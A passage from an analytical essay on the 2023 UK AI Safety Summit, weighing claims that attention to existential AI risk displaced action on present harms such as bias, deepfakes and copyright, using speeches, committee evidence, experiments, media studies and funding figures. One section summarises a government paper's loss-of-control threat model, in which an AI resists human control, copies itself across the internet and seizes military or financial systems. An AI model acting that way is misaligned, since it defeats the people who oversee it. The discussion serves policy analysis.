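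Kuszynski used the "science fiction" label to recommend light regulation by existing bodies, and Crane used it to recommend trade unionism. The technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker complained in the *Guardian* about the attention given to a "Terminator-style" threat. An opinion article in City A.M., *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point*, asked ministers to concentrate on the quality of work and said that a failure to agree on "human-centred AI" would be "the real existential crisis". These writers agreed on little beyond taking the risk off the agenda, since calling it science fiction is a reason to remove it but no guide to what should replace it.

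### The academics

The many academic opinions that journalists collected that week were more mixed than the phrase "experts say" suggests. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that Gina Neff of Cambridge said at a Royal Society panel on 25 October that monopoly and the question of who would gain from AI were not on the agenda at Bletchley. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, complained about "a small basket of speculative risks" and worried that one company would come to dominate AI, as in internet search.

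In the Science Media Centre's collection on Sunak's speech, Mike Cook of King's College London wrote that "emotive claims" about terrorism and extinction distracted people from current risks. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary thought extinction "far less likely" than disruption to jobs. Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, the professional body for computing, said AI "won't grow up like The Terminator". BCS had gathered over 1,300 signatures for a statement that AI was not an existential threat, according to its *Open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good*.

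Most of these were brief assertions, but Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, gave a technical reason. Part of the fear about language models came from "emergent abilities", skills that larger models seem to gain without being trained for them. If a model can gain a skill without warning, it might gain a dangerous one. His team had concluded that the models' command of language, their memory and their ability to complete a task after seeing a few examples explained the effect. They found no emergent ability to reason, so he saw no hidden hazards and no existential threat, and he doubted that simply making models bigger would change this.

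This argument is better than any comparison with films because evidence from later models could disprove it. It applies mainly to loss of control, since a model with only memory and fluency might still give someone instructions for a dangerous procedure in its training data.

Several academics used the language of science fiction to praise the government. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed a shift away from "science fiction inspired existential risks" towards practical regulation. Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford had expected "far-fetched long-term risks" to dominate and was relieved that the papers officials published with Sunak's speech said more about near-term harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, a critic of the emphasis on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the Declaration, according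 to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. Kuszynski thought science-fiction concerns had prevailed at the same summit, but she was judging its emphasis rather than the official texts, which did address present harms.

The table shows which of the five claims each main critic made. It includes only claims they stated explicitly, so the word "speculative" on its own does not count.

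| Critic | Improbable | Distant | Untestable | Displaces present harms | Serves companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (TUC) | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Satija (Amnesty International) | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Marsh | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Kuszynski (ConservativeHome) | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hinted |
| Crane | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cook (Science Media Centre) | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
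| Tayyar Madabushi (Science Media Centre) | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |

Displacement is the one claim they all made, mostly on the strength of the summit's agenda alone.

### Did the agenda serve the companies?

The open letter said that the corporations building frontier systems were the ones who "now seek to shape the rules". Many critics made similar points that autumn but had different mechanisms in mind.

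The plainest objection was about access. The companies had seats at Bletchley and the unions did not, and Sunak made this look worse by ending the summit with an on-stage interview of Elon Musk. Another objection was regulatory capture. LeCun made that charge on 29 October against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name, according to ITPro's *Can the UK's AI Safety Summit succeed?*. A third was that the focus on future models kept regulators away from products that companies were already selling. Some critics also thought that frightening talk about AI was a kind of advertising. Marsh raised this as the most cynical reading, and Peta Masters, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that frontier developers gained by mystifying non-specialists.

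If companies were using fear of AI to shut out rivals (capture), they needed governments to pass demanding rules on frontier models, whereas using it to protect their current products (deflection) required few rules of any sort. Deflection fits what happened in Britain better. Sunak promised not to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet understand, and the companies' commitments on testing were voluntary. Mittelstadt called this "the tail wagging the dog", because it left the private sector to decide what the law could later address. He pointed out that data protection and discrimination laws had come long before the technology they now governed.

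But the government's reluctance to regulate predated its interest in extreme risks. Ministers had set out their light-touch, sector-by-sector approach in a white paper in March 2023, when they were talking about growth and innovation. Companies may have been pleased with a summit that imposed nothing on them, but ministers would probably have imposed nothing anyway. Britain's AI minister told City A.M. (*‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*) that he would "absolutely hate" to see the big labs capture regulation. Any minister would say that, but it was easy to say honestly when Britain had no rules on frontier models.

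The critics had interests too. Stability AI competed with the larger labs that Brooks feared would dominate. The City A.M. article on the quality of work came from an organisation that wanted the new institute to fund pilots like its own "Workplace AI Sandbox".

Responding to Sunak's speech, Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh thought the institute was a sensible idea but expected it to work closely with the dominant companies on "very specific national security threats", at the expense of wider public interests. Ministers added "security" to the institute's name more than a year later.

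### The replies

Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, answered the critics after the summit. He agreed that privacy, bias and disinformation were important, but thought it "complacent and absurd" to treat the safety of a future superintelligence as a trivial or worthless concern. He found it "even more risible" that anyone thought "tech bros" had promoted existential risk to distract people from the harms they were causing. But he acknowledged "a genuine danger" of regulatory capture.

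This is a fair answer to Kuszynski, who had told policymakers to leave the subject to philosophers, but not to the open letter, whose signatories never called work on future systems worthless. Chace met the charge of deflection with scorn and no argument. He could have argued that a company that wants regulators to ignore it has better methods than announcing that its products might end the human race.

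Wheeler attacked Sunak's enthusiasm for catching benefit cheats but defended his focus, saying the risks in the government's paper were "not over-hyped". She used the critics' own evidence that governments had fallen behind on AI's concrete harms because they acted after the damage was done, and argued that they could not afford to repeat this with larger dangers. She added in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* that a summit could not cover everything in two days, and that it was right to take up problems that had emerged suddenly and needed several countries to act together.

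Her one misgiving, which helps the campaigners' case, was that officials had moved from discussing foundation models to discussing frontier models. She worried that a rule written for frontier models might stop applying to a dangerous model as soon as somebody released a better one. She also thought that specialised biology tools currently posed more of a risk than frontier models did.

At a London conference in September, before the letter appeared, Stuart Russell criticised the idea that a distant risk can wait. He imagined aliens emailing to say that they would arrive in a decade or two, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply (Fortune, 2023). Russell agreed with the campaigners that technology companies had too much influence, but he drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the companies had held up regulation for so long that officials were now "running around like headless chickens"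 trying to work out how to control AI.

Russell did not claim that the danger was already present. When a fellow witness, Professor Blunsom, told a Lords inquiry that he put language models in the "limited risk" space, Russell replied that he "would not completely disagree" about the models as they then existed, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Anthony Cohn, a computer scientist at Leeds, thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent" and that deepfakes and biased outputs were more urgent. Cohn still wanted governments to start negotiating rules at once, because international agreements take a long time to reach.

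There was surprisingly little opposition to the campaigners' central request that ministers should not neglect present harms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who studies extreme risks from AI, welcomed the Declaration but warned in the same statement that attention to the frontier "must not detract" from work on harms to vulnerable communities. Britain's national academies asked for attention to both in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. One expert quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) said that killer robots were "not top of my worry list" and listed disinformation, biased public services, cyberattacks and biochemical weapons as problems that each needed a different solution. The same expert gave Sunak credit for a good start.

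## The government's defence of its focus

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before most of his critics made the same point, Rishi Sunak conceded that the worst dangers of AI were unlikely. He said some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk. The government therefore had to explain why its summit would cover a danger the prime minister thought improbable.

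Ministers and officials argued that an unlikely disaster can still merit preparation and that existing regulators could deal with present harms. They also said that companies could not test their own models properly for threats to national security, and that a limited agenda made it easier to find common ground with countries such as China.

### Sunak at the Royal Society

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, and criminals who might use AI for cyber-attacks, fraud or child sexual abuse. He left loss of control over AI until last and placed it among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted a statement in which hundreds of experts had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and added that he did not want to be "alarmist".

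Rishi Sunak's main argument was that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be incredibly serious if they came about. People insure their houses for the same reason. The argument is strongest when preparation is cheap and takes a long time. Both were true of testing AI models in 2023, when hardly any government knew how to do it.

But the argument doesn't establish how much preparation is enough. Sunak gave no probability, and a remote danger can deserve some attention without deserving most of a summit. A campaigner could accept his claims about severity and still ask why bias had only part of one of the eight roundtables.

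Sunak also argued that leaders had to take the risks seriously because many of the biggest AI developers were warning of them. This support was weaker than he made it sound, because those developers had the commercial interest that the Government Office for Science had warned about.

Sunak described these grave consequences but proposed no new law. He said that Britain had a presumption in favour of innovation, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That is a good reason not to prescribe how companies should build a safe model, but a poor reason not to make them submit their models for testing, which is how a government would come to understand them. Someone who feared loss of control more than Sunak did could therefore be as dissatisfied with his speech as the campaigners were.

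### How officials handled the disagreement

The UK government published its discussion paper on frontier AI alongside the speech. The paper, written by officials, said it was not a statement of policy. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Paul Christiano, a researcher who had long worried about loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of inflated claims about AI.

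The officials said openly that experts agreed on little. They cited surveys in which the median researcher gave human-level machine intelligence a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2035, but noted that others had criticised the surveys. They added that many researchers, "if not most", do not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years and "do not agree that it is a concern". They also acknowledged that earlier predictions of imminent breakthroughs had often failed.

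They were similarly cautious about biological weapons. Models could already give some laboratory instructions, but it was unclear whether they helped an attacker more than a web search would, because no study had yet compared the two.

They called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They wrote that it would require an AI system with a disposition to reduce human control, either because somebody gave it that goal or because its training produced one by accident. The system would also need the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. To cause a catastrophe, it would also have to gain control of something important, such as military or financial systems. They wrote that no current system could copy itself and adapt across the internet without help, although some could do parts of the task.

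They also described a slower route, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until taking control back becomes too difficult. They gave the familiar examples of algorithms that recommended extremist videos and medical software that misdiagnosed patients. They suggested that discrimination by a model could count as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI do what its developers intend. If so, research on bias overlaps with research on loss of control, which is a better answer to the displacement claim than anything in Sunak's speech. But this answer doesn't cover harm from systems that do what their designers intended, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

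The paper's main weakness is its deliberate focus on evidence for the risks. It reports that sceptics existed but rarely explains why they were sceptical, so a reader learns in detail how AI might escape control and very little about why many researchers thought it wouldn't. It concludes that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". Research into an uncertain danger is reasonable, but a government has to consider likelihood when it decides how much to do and what to leave undone.

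Government officials' estimates also gave the critics some support. Job Market Monitor's *AI Capabilities and Risks in UK* (2023) reproduces a passage in which officials judged that the most likely and most damaging risks up to 2025 were digital ones, such as cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation and images of child abuse. Most of these were harms people were already suffering.

### The organisers before MPs

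The fullest defence is in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 8 November, six days after the summit closed. The two witnesses were Matt Clifford, who ran a company that invested in technology start-ups and had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and Emran Mian, the director general for digital technologies at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

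Clifford's case for urgency rested on how unpredictably AI models were becoming more capable, and had little to do with superintelligence. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment reliably produced more capable models, but even their makers could not predict what a new one could do in a particular field, and companies would offer it to almost anyone. He thought the risk from existing models was "relatively low", but he wanted the government to be ready before the next ones arrived.

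This is a good reply to critics who said the danger was distant, because Clifford was talking about the following year. He rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks for the same reason. But it is an argument from uncertainty, so it is a stronger case for finding out what the new models can do than for any particular fear about them.

Committee member Stephen Metcalfe asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford said the question interested science-fiction writers but made no difference to the harm. He argued that someone killed by a killer robot would not care whether it was sentient, and neither would a job applicant discriminated against by a machine. He thought sentience extremely unlikely, but said that intelligent people at the forefront of the field believed human-level AI was possible within a decade.

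### Whether bias was a safety risk

Greg Clark, the Conservative former cabinet minister who chaired the committee, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied. Clifford and Mian said that reports of a split between present and future risks had been overdone, and Mian called the supposed opposition between civil society and technical organisations "massively oversold".

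Clifford had evidence that the organisers had not ignored the subject. Staff from the new institute had opened one of the summit's roundtables with a demonstration in which they changed a model's cues about a user's social class. The model gave less ambitious advice when the cues suggested that the user was working class.

The witnesses were less definite later in the session. Clifford said he expected "fierce international debate" on questions including whether to treat bias and unequal economic effects as safety issues. After describing the demonstration, he said it was "semantics" whether the result was a safety question. Mian told Clark that safety included "issues that are presenting now", but he had earlier called problems with deploying AI "non-safety issues", which he was content to leave to existing regulators.

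Clark then asked about software that screens tenants. He wanted to know where the government's directions to regulators were, if bias in that software was a safety issue. Mian said he was not certain that regulators needed any.

The organisers were willing to examine bias in frontier models, and the institute had already done so, but they did not regard a landlord's screening program as their concern, whether or not they called its faults a safety risk. The campaigners' best examples were programs of that kind, so Clifford could agree that bias was a safety risk without giving them anything they had asked for.

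### Why governments should do the testing

Sunak had objected to AI companies "marking their own homework". Clifford gave two practical reasons for the objection. Companies don't know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them, because much of that knowledge is secret. They also face pressure to release products quickly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and he doubted that it could wait so long again. Mian added that the science of testing was new, which made it suitable for public funding.

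The point about secret knowledge is the strongest part of the government's case, and few critics tried to answer it. A campaign group cannot check whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent, because the test requires dangerous expertise and legal permission to use it. The government's other reasons are less specific to extreme risks. A company in a hurry may also neglect its tests for racial bias, and the science of testing for bias was incomplete too. These reasons support public testing in general but don't explain why extreme risks should come first.

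The summit's agreement to let governments test new models for the most extreme risks also relied on goodwill. Clifford acknowledged that it was "not a law", and that in theory the nine developers who had joined could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The institute was not asking for a model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. Clifford's principle was that testers should have the same form of access as the public. If a company offered a chatbot, the testers would use the chatbot, but if it planned to let people download the model, they would need the whole model.

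Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He said that small firms did not have to open their models to inspectors, and that a company building something unusually powerful should face extra scrutiny. This addresses the fear of capture, but not the opposite complaint that large companies had escaped binding rules.

### Leaving present harms to other regulators

Mian argued that Britain already had regulators to deal with present harms. The Information Commissioner had taken enforcement action over AI and personal data, the competition authority was studying foundation models, and the medicines regulator was working on AI in healthcare. Because AI would spread through every part of the economy, he said, regulators who understood each sector were best placed to control it. He said the government had concentrated on the safety of frontier models because that was where the gap was.

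In principle this fully answers the displacement claim. A summit does not have to discuss welfare fraud software if another body is competent to supervise it, and the campaigners did not show that time spent on biological weapons was taken from that body. Clifford added that, outside the most capable models, AI mostly changed the scale of problems, not their nature. A faked photograph of Clark could have misled his voters before AI existed. To cope with thousands of such photographs, regulators might need more staff and skills, but not necessarily new powers. Metcalfe reported that a senior lecturer at MIT had told the committee much the same about existing law.

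But the reply depends on the regulators being able to do the job, and Clark spent much of the session showing that the department had not established that they could. Mian said the Information Commissioner needed no new powers, but when Clark asked to see the assessment behind that view, he said he would have to take the request back to the department. Mian also did not know whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes disrupting an election, and said the department would address this in its response to the AI white paper consultation. Clark thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed changing.

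The government's record on transparency was also poor. Its standard for public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they used was voluntary, and according to Clark only six reports had appeared in more than a year. He contrasted this with a draft American order that would make federal agencies account for AI in policing, immigration decisions and housing. He also quoted Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who had said that Britain could set up its institute "a lot quicker" than the United States. Kamala Harris had announced that the American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators, but Mian said it was too early to say whether the British one would.

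Mian's best point was that Parliament was already changing the law. It had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. Clark replied that this proved his case, since regulators in those areas were getting new powers because they had needed them. Mian agreed that whether to legislate further was "finely balanced".

Near the end, asked how ministers got advice on AI, Mian mentioned the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's unit for responsible uses of data. Clark asked whether ministers had abolished that board. Mian said they had, because its members' terms had ended, and Clark pointed out that members were normally replaced when their terms ended. The exchange weakened the government's defence more than it first seemed to, because the government was justifying its focus on the frontier by pointing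 to its work elsewhere, and it had just closed one of the bodies that advised on that work.

### China and the value of a narrow agenda

Sunak invited China to the summit, arguing that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. Clifford counted China's agreement to the Bletchley Declaration among the summit's main achievements, and said the organisers had kept the text "relatively high-level" to secure it.

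His account of the negotiations suggests why a narrower agenda helped. He named three difficult subjects: whether companies should release open models, whether bias and economic inequality belonged under safety, and what to do when only a few companies in a few countries could afford to build the most powerful systems. Campaigners wanted to discuss the last two. Even governments that distrust each other have reason to fear a terrorist with a biological weapon, but a summit built around the campaigners' subjects might well have ended without a joint text.

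The Declaration weakens this argument, because China also accepted its passages on human rights, fairness and bias. Neither those passages nor the ones on catastrophic harm imposed any duties.

China also had no part in the agreement on testing, which was the summit's most practical result. Aaron Bell, another committee member, asked whether it had refused. Clifford said there had been no disagreement. He said the organisers had always planned a separate session for countries that trusted each other on security, and Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers anyway. This explains the decision, but China's absence limited what the invitation achieved. China helped describe the danger and agreed to contribute to a scientific report on it, but joined no arrangement for checking models.

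### The securo-pragmatists

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit and thought it was a very good idea. In his commentary for the Blavatnik School of Government, he divided the participants into three groups. The "doomers" feared that AI would threaten human existence, and he named Stuart Russell as their most eloquent advocate. The "optimists", led at Bletchley by Meta, thought its dangers relatively mild. Martin put himself among the "securo-pragmatists", somewhere between the two but closer to the optimists.

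Securo-pragmatists see a series of separate problems. Some are already here, such as disinformation and bias in public services, and others are expected, such as larger cyber-attacks and easier access to biological weapons. Each needs its own remedy, because helping workers who lose their jobs has nothing to do with keeping military systems under human control. Martin concluded that there was no single thing called AI safety. He did favour one general principle from cyber security, that systems should be secure by design and that those who make and run them should be liable if they are not.

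Martin's warning about priorities came from experience. A decade or two before Bletchley, governments had concentrated on preventing a "Cyber 9/11", a single devastating attack, and he thought that threat had turned out to be "close to non-existent". Meanwhile they had paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which criminals and hostile states exploited every day. "Hype hurts security," he wrote. This is more persuasive than Nick Clegg's list of moral panics because Martin was describing how the same kind of official had misdirected effort in the same field.

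The comparison has limits. Cyber-attacks rarely kill people, and a company can usually restore its systems afterwards, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. A wrong forecast about computer security is also weak evidence that a forecast about biology will be wrong. Martin accepted that even the most extreme optimist would agree to some monitoring of existential risk, but he disputed how much of a limited effort should go to it.

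Martin also thought Sunak had struggled to describe a remote threat while promoting AI's benefits, and quoted a headline in which the prime minister told people not to be alarmist about something he compared to nuclear war. He thought Harris had handled this better by acknowledging the existential risks while making clear that her government was concentrating on practical ones.

### The Lords' verdict

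*Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024 by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The cross-party committee supported the government's general approach and called the summit a significant achievement, but found that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

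In July 2023 ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and adoption of AI. In September they disbanded the advisory board that Clark would later ask about. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that the government had pivoted into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

Government witnesses disagreed about how much had changed. Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said the work was still balanced even though the public rhetoric had shifted, and the committee found several programmes on fairness, research and business adoption that supported her view. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, defended the order of priorities, saying there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that ministers should deal with it before turning to the opportunities. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, admitted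 that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. He said the advisory bodies had gone because the government needed to be more agile.

The peers' complaint resembled Clegg's more than the campaigners'. They mainly wanted ministers to do more to promote opportunity, through computing power, skills and support for university spin-outs. Their chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing a "potential AI goldrush" out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI*. But they also asked for faster action on discrimination, fraud and disinformation, and for ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers.

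The committee also distinguished existential risk from catastrophe, which its chair had combined in one phrase. It considered fears of existential risk "exaggerated" and a distraction from more immediate priorities. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, and judged one unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". It recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models because it thought relying on the promises of a few companies would be "naïve".

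The committee asked for more than Sunak had offered on extreme risks short of extinction. Ministers could cite it in support of the institute and its testing, but not of the voluntary agreement on which the testing depended. Its dismissal of existential risk carries less weight because the inquiry looked only three years ahead. That is long enough to assess a risk such as fraud, but many people who feared losing control of AI were worried about a later period.

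Donelan (2024) sent the government's reply on 17 April, agreeing that large language models would bring a transformation comparable to the invention of the internet. The reply largely accepted the recommendations on balancing opportunities and risks, according to DataGuidance's *Government issues response to Communication and Digital Committee report on LLMs* (2024). This was easy to concede because Camrose had already told the committee that he hoped to talk about safety and innovation with equal emphasis.

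Stowell (2024) responded on 2 May and welcomed the agreement on the stakes and the overall approach. By then her sharpest criticism was about copyright. She called the government's work on it "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, and accused ministers of avoiding taking sides. Peers did not debate the report until 21 November 2024, when Labour was in office and had promised its own law on the most powerful models. Lord Vallance, a Labour science minister, replied to the debate, as Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records.

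## Did attention to extreme risks displace action on present harms?

Nick Clegg and the campaigners wanted very different things from the government, but both complained that extreme risks were taking attention away from present harms. Attention to extreme risks need not reduce work on present harms, even though ministers, journalists and voters all have limited time. A minister who takes an interest in AI disasters may neglect something unrelated, such as space policy, and a voter who worries about one danger from AI may start to notice others.

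Researchers have tested the displacement claim on thousands of members of the public. For budgets and laws, the only evidence is the record of what governments did, and anyone using it has to guess what ministers would have done otherwise.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

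Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how ratings for immediate harms changed among people who had read the existential headlines. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some differences will appear by chance, so the last column gives probabilities adjusted for this. A probability below 0.05 normally counts as statistically significant.

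| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February (3,000 Americans) | Could AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May (1,500 Britons, 1,500 Americans) | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May | How significant would they be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June (4,800 Americans) | Could AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
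| June | Could AI cause them? | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June | How significant would they be? | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one from February is statistically significant. The existential headlines did raise ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in June thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and about equally significant if they happened.

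The one fall, in May, deserves more attention than it has had. It was clearly significant before the adjustment and only just missed the threshold afterwards. It did not recur in June, when the estimates were consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, by a rough calculation from the published figures. But May was the only experiment with British participants, and the June repeat was entirely American, so the results leave open a small effect in Britain. The fall may also be due to contrast, since someone who has just read about human extinction may give a biased loan decision a lower score without caring any less about it.

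The title of the article is stronger than its findings. The text says, more fairly, that Hoes and Gilardi did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction, and Hoes said in a University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. When she announced the results, she called fears of extinction "sci-fi doom". The phrase annoyed the blogger who wrote *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, but he also pointed out that if she had a bias, it ran against her own finding.

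The experiments provide little evidence about how an issue gets onto the agenda. Every participant had to answer questions about bias and job loss, so the questionnaire brought those harms to mind. In ordinary life, an editor can drop a story about a faulty benefits system to make room for one about killer robots, and readers never learn what they missed. The participants also saw five headlines once, while Sunak's ministers spent months preparing for a summit. Ministers have limited time, so one issue can displace another in their schedules more easily than in the public's concerns.

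*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individual concern from institutions' choices about funding, expertise and regulation, and it treats the wider question as contested. On the other side, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Campaigners who want the public to act on AI have reached a conclusion that fits the experiments. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of them work in advocacy and communications and have a professional interest in which messages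 work, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that extinction captured the public's imagination.

### What the newspapers covered

British news coverage of AI's harms was mostly about other things. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify 2,114 articles from 18 British news sites, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described some harm from AI. One article could fall into several categories:

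- misuse by malicious people: 38.0%
- social, economic and environmental harm: 36.8%
- discrimination and toxic content: 21.2%
- safety failures and limitations of AI systems: 18.9%
- misinformation: 18.4%

These categories don't separate extreme risks from present harms, as the British argument does. Misuse combines biological weapons with scams and faked images, and safety combines loss of control with ordinary unreliability. But loss of control probably featured in fewer than one in five of the articles, since it falls within the safety category. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 27 countries, ranks existential risk fourth among six kinds of harm in European coverage and fifth elsewhere, and calls it a small but "not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage.

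The sample is limited, since the *Guardian* supplied 38% of the British articles and the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified across all the countries in the study, partly because of paywalls. The percentages also cover the whole period together. To show that Bletchley pushed other stories out, researchers would need to compare the number of articles on bias or benefits software in the weeks before, during and after the summit. If editors ran more stories about AI overall, the share about discrimination could shrink without the number falling.

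### Where the money went

Sunak's government gave its taskforce an initial £100 million in April 2023. In February 2024 it offered existing regulators a total of £10 million to develop their AI skills. DSIT (2025), the technology department, allocated £66 million to the institute for the financial year 2025/26, more than six times what the regulators had received to prepare for AI across the whole economy. Ministers were relying on those regulators to deal with present harms, as Emran Mian had told MPs, but gave them very little extra help.

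But the comparison exaggerates the gap. The £10 million was added to the regulators' ordinary budgets, which also pay for work on AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, gets most of its money for data protection from fees paid by organisations that handle personal data, and the same budget pays for investigations into a company's hiring software and into lost hospital records. The institute's £66 million, by contrast, covers everything it does, including its work on societal impacts.

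The institute's money is also research money, which ministers could not simply have spent on inspectors. It was less than half of one per cent of DSIT's £13.9 billion research and development budget that year, and slightly less than the £70 million for the Arts and Humanities Research Council. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has since committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages about six times the institute's 2025/26 funding each year, and the government presents it mainly as a way to get benefits from AI.

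If Ian Hogarth had not turned the taskforce towards safety, its £100 million would probably have gone on the growth and public-service projects ministers first had in mind, rather than on helping benefits claimants or people refused loans. The work on extreme risks therefore mainly displaced spending on industrial policy, which is closer to the Lords committee's complaint than to the campaigners'.

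The institute did fund research on society's exposure to AI, although the government has never set a fixed share for it. In May 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, meaning how hospitals, banks, elections and other parts of society could withstand AI's effects. That autumn it opened a first round of grants worth £4 million, with deepfakes and misinformation among the subjects. In March 2025, after it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems, with grants of up to £200,000 a project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It now puts its total grant funding at more than £15 million. Grants are a small part of its spending and don't show how its staff divided their time, which is a better measure of its priorities.

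Private grants also provide some evidence. In August 2023, three months after hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. A foundation may take a year or more to change its priorities, so this rules out only a sudden collapse in support. In Britain, civil-society groups described themselves as "critically underfunded" after the summit, but they did not claim that attention to extreme risks was the cause.

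### What happened to the law

The most damaging sign that ministers had neglected present harms because of extreme risks would be a law that passed late or not at all. The Online Safety Act became law on the day of Sunak's Royal Society speech. Parliament's record on the four subjects raised most often is mixed, but the causes of delay are fairly easy to identify.

| Present harm | What governments did | What slowed it down |
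|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes | Sharing them became an offence in January 2024, under the Online Safety Act. Parliament made creating them an offence in 2025, and ministers brought this into force in early 2026. | The 2024 election ended a first attempt |
| Automated decisions | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed more decisions without human involvement, with a right to challenge them | The 2024 election ended an earlier bill |
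| Copyright | Talks on a voluntary code failed by early 2024. Labour consulted on a new exception for AI training, and the 2025 act required ministers to report on the issue. | Artists and AI companies could not agree |
| Children online | Platforms' duties to protect children applied from July 2025. Ministers also proposed an offence of possessing AI tools made to generate child abuse images. | Ofcom, the regulator, had to write detailed codes |

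None of these delays came from work on frontier AI. On copyright, the Lords committee had told ministers in February 2024 to end the dispute by legislation if necessary, and to give rights holders a way to check whether developers had used their work, according to Research Live (2024). In a May 2024 letter published by UK Parliament, Baroness Stowell said the government's reluctance to act amounted to a "de facto endorsement" of what technology companies were doing. Copyright later became one of the reasons for the delay to the frontier bill, so in that case a present harm helped delay the law on extreme risks.

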